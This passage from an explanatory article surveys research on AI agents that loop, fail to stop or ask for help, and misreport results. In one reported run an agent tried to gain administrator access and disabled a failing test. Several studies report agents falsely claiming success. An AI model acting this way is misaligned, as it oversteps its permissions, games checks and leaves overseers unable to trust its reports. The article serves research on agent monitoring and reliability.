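A version of DeLoop trained on more varied tasks reduced loops by 5.5 to 32.8 percentage points in four other test environments. Success rates there changed by no more than two points. DeLoop also made the agent less likely to repeat a call when repeating it made sense. The repeat rate fell from 51.7% to 36.1% at points where the same call had earlier returned something different. This side effect could matter more in coding than in puzzles, because a coding agent has to rerun the same test after each patch.

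DeLoop probably can't teach an agent to abandon a wrong diagnosis. Five different patches for a slow server contain no repeated call, so they produce no training pairs. If the agent reran the failing test and then lengthened the wait again, the method would treat the longer wait as the preferred action because it broke the loop. A spiral of alarmed emails also produces no training pairs, since each email is new.

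### Stopping and asking for help

A limit on steps or cost ends fix loops and spirals whatever the agent believes. It doesn't solve the task, but it can save many tokens. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (2026), agents that worked on impossible tasks until they failed used 2.3 to 5.0 times as many tokens as when they stopped early.

A step limit is hard to set tightly because it has to leave room for normal work. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) placed obstacles such as a read-only source folder in otherwise solvable repair tasks. Their limit of 80 steps was enough for 98.5% of runs without a lasting obstacle. But agents typically had enough evidence of an obstacle by about step 7 or 8, so they could waste more than 70 steps before reaching the limit.

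A tighter limit on actions mostly stops agents that aren't repeating themselves. *DetourBench* (2026) limits agents to 1.5 times the fewest actions a task requires. Of 99 failed runs, 95 reached this limit, but only 7.6% of their steps were duplicate or invalid actions, so blocking duplicates would have saved few steps.

Telling an agent about its limit doesn't teach it when to stop. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions to answer with a search tool that sometimes returned only irrelevant text. When asked, the models called these results useless 97–100% of the time. Yet after five useless results in a row, five of the seven agents gave an answer on at most 7% of questions. When the researchers told small models that they had eight actions, the models gave most of their answers on the eighth. With sixteen, they waited until the sixteenth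 and did no better.

One harness allowed the agent only to give its final answer once it had judged five consecutive results useless. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions and got 114 right, whereas without the rule it answered only one of them. The rule counts the agent's judgments about results, so the calls don't have to be identical to trigger it. A similar rule could count failed patches and make the agent test its diagnosis before writing another patch. This is untested, and testing a diagnosis would be harder than answering a question, where the agent can fall back on what it remembers.

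Sometimes an agent can't make progress without help from a person. *Knowing When to Stop* covers 19,371 runs by eight models. Where progress required outside help, agents collected enough evidence of this in 98.6% of runs, but 33.5% still used up their whole budget. The researchers knew each obstacle and defined in advance what counted as enough evidence, so it may have looked less conclusive to the agents. But in some runs the evidence was clear. In one, Gemini 3.5 Flash had found by step 5 that it couldn't write to the source folder or change its permissions, yet it kept retrying, tried to gain administrator access and disabled the failing test.

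When the researchers added a tool for handing the task to a person, the share of runs that used up the budget fell from 34.0% to 6.7%. Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool. It benefited more from a monitor in the harness that prompted it to review its remaining work, which raised its success rate after the obstacle was gone from 7.6% to 21.8%. Agents with the handover tool made a few requests too early, and 35.7% of requests only partly described the agent's progress and checks.

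Agents that are good at completing tasks aren't necessarily good at recognizing when to decline them. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of similar tasks, one of which they should complete and the other decline. The best model got both right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, the models did 21 percentage points better on the tasks they should complete than on those they should decline.

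Agents can also ask too often. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) combines two measures into one score: the share of obstacles an agent asks about and the share of its questions that are useful. An agent that finds 80% of the obstacles by asking 50 questions scores only 14.5%. Training a 32-billion-parameter model on this score made it better at asking for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) approaches the same problem mathematically. When an agent has finished its other work but still lacks a piece of information, the best policy uses the number of failed searches and two thresholds to determine whether it should search again or ask.

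Handing over to a person can end a fix loop even if the agent misdescribes the problem. The agent that misread "sudo: not found" would have asked for administrator rights it already had, and a person could have told it so. This only works if the agent judges that it needs help and someone is there to respond. Claude 3.5 Sonnet repeatedly asked for help in Vending-Bench, a simulation with no support team to reply.

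The harness can also fail to pass a problem to the agent meant to fix it. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, a step was missing a dependency that had no backup, and the harness retried the step five times without calling the repair agent.

### Honest reports and independent checks

An agent that stops should also report whether it has succeeded. *RUIBench* (2026) tested coding agents that controlled robots. At the end of failed runs, the agents claimed success 82.1% of the time with Claude Code and 70.9% with Codex, usually without checking the scene again. A fresh model that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognized most of these claims as false. Telling the agent when an action failed reduced the share of failed runs with such claims only from 87.5% to 81.2%, since a task can fail even when every action works as intended.

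Coding agents can also claim success falsely. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that passed 225 tests, uploaded its changes and reported that it was done, but had put the changes in a different branch from the one the user had asked about. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI now track false claims of success in their own models.

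Independent verification may make such claims much rarer. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found a rate of 3% in settings where a separate process could verify the agent's actions and 44–52% in settings without one. The kinds of task also differed between these settings, so verification may not explain the whole gap.

A remedy triggered by identical calls can't detect a false belief, because a true belief could lead to the same calls. If the test server really were slow, the agent would be right to wait one second, then ten, and then retry, and its first patches could fail with the same error. These patches form a fix loop only because the server is listening on port 8080. That fact doesn't appear in any of the agent's calls or their results, so someone or something has to get it from the environment.

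A useful check would test an assumption behind the patches rather than rerun the price test. For example, it could list the ports the server is using or, in Vending-Bench, the products in storage. A harness could run such checks after a few failures, whether or not the agent is stuck. They take little time or compute and discard no work, so an unnecessary check does far less harm than an unnecessary restart.

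Guo and colleagues' genomics agent already uses a simple check of this kind. After each step, the harness inspects the files on disk instead of relying on the model's report. In 169 steps, it overrode the model 15 times because the model had not reported success but the output was valid. In six of these cases, the model had finished the work but kept going until it reached its limit of 200 tool calls.

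The check mostly confirms that the files exist and have the right general form, so it misses many errors. It caught only 39 of the 87 faults the researchers planted. Comparing the output with known correct results caught all 12 files that looked valid but contained wrong numbers. However, developers rarely have such results for a new task.

Even a correct check can mislead if the agent makes it only once. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which an outside process reintroduced a database fault about once per second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tried writing to the database and succeeded before the fault returned. A second check a few seconds later would probably have revealed the problem.
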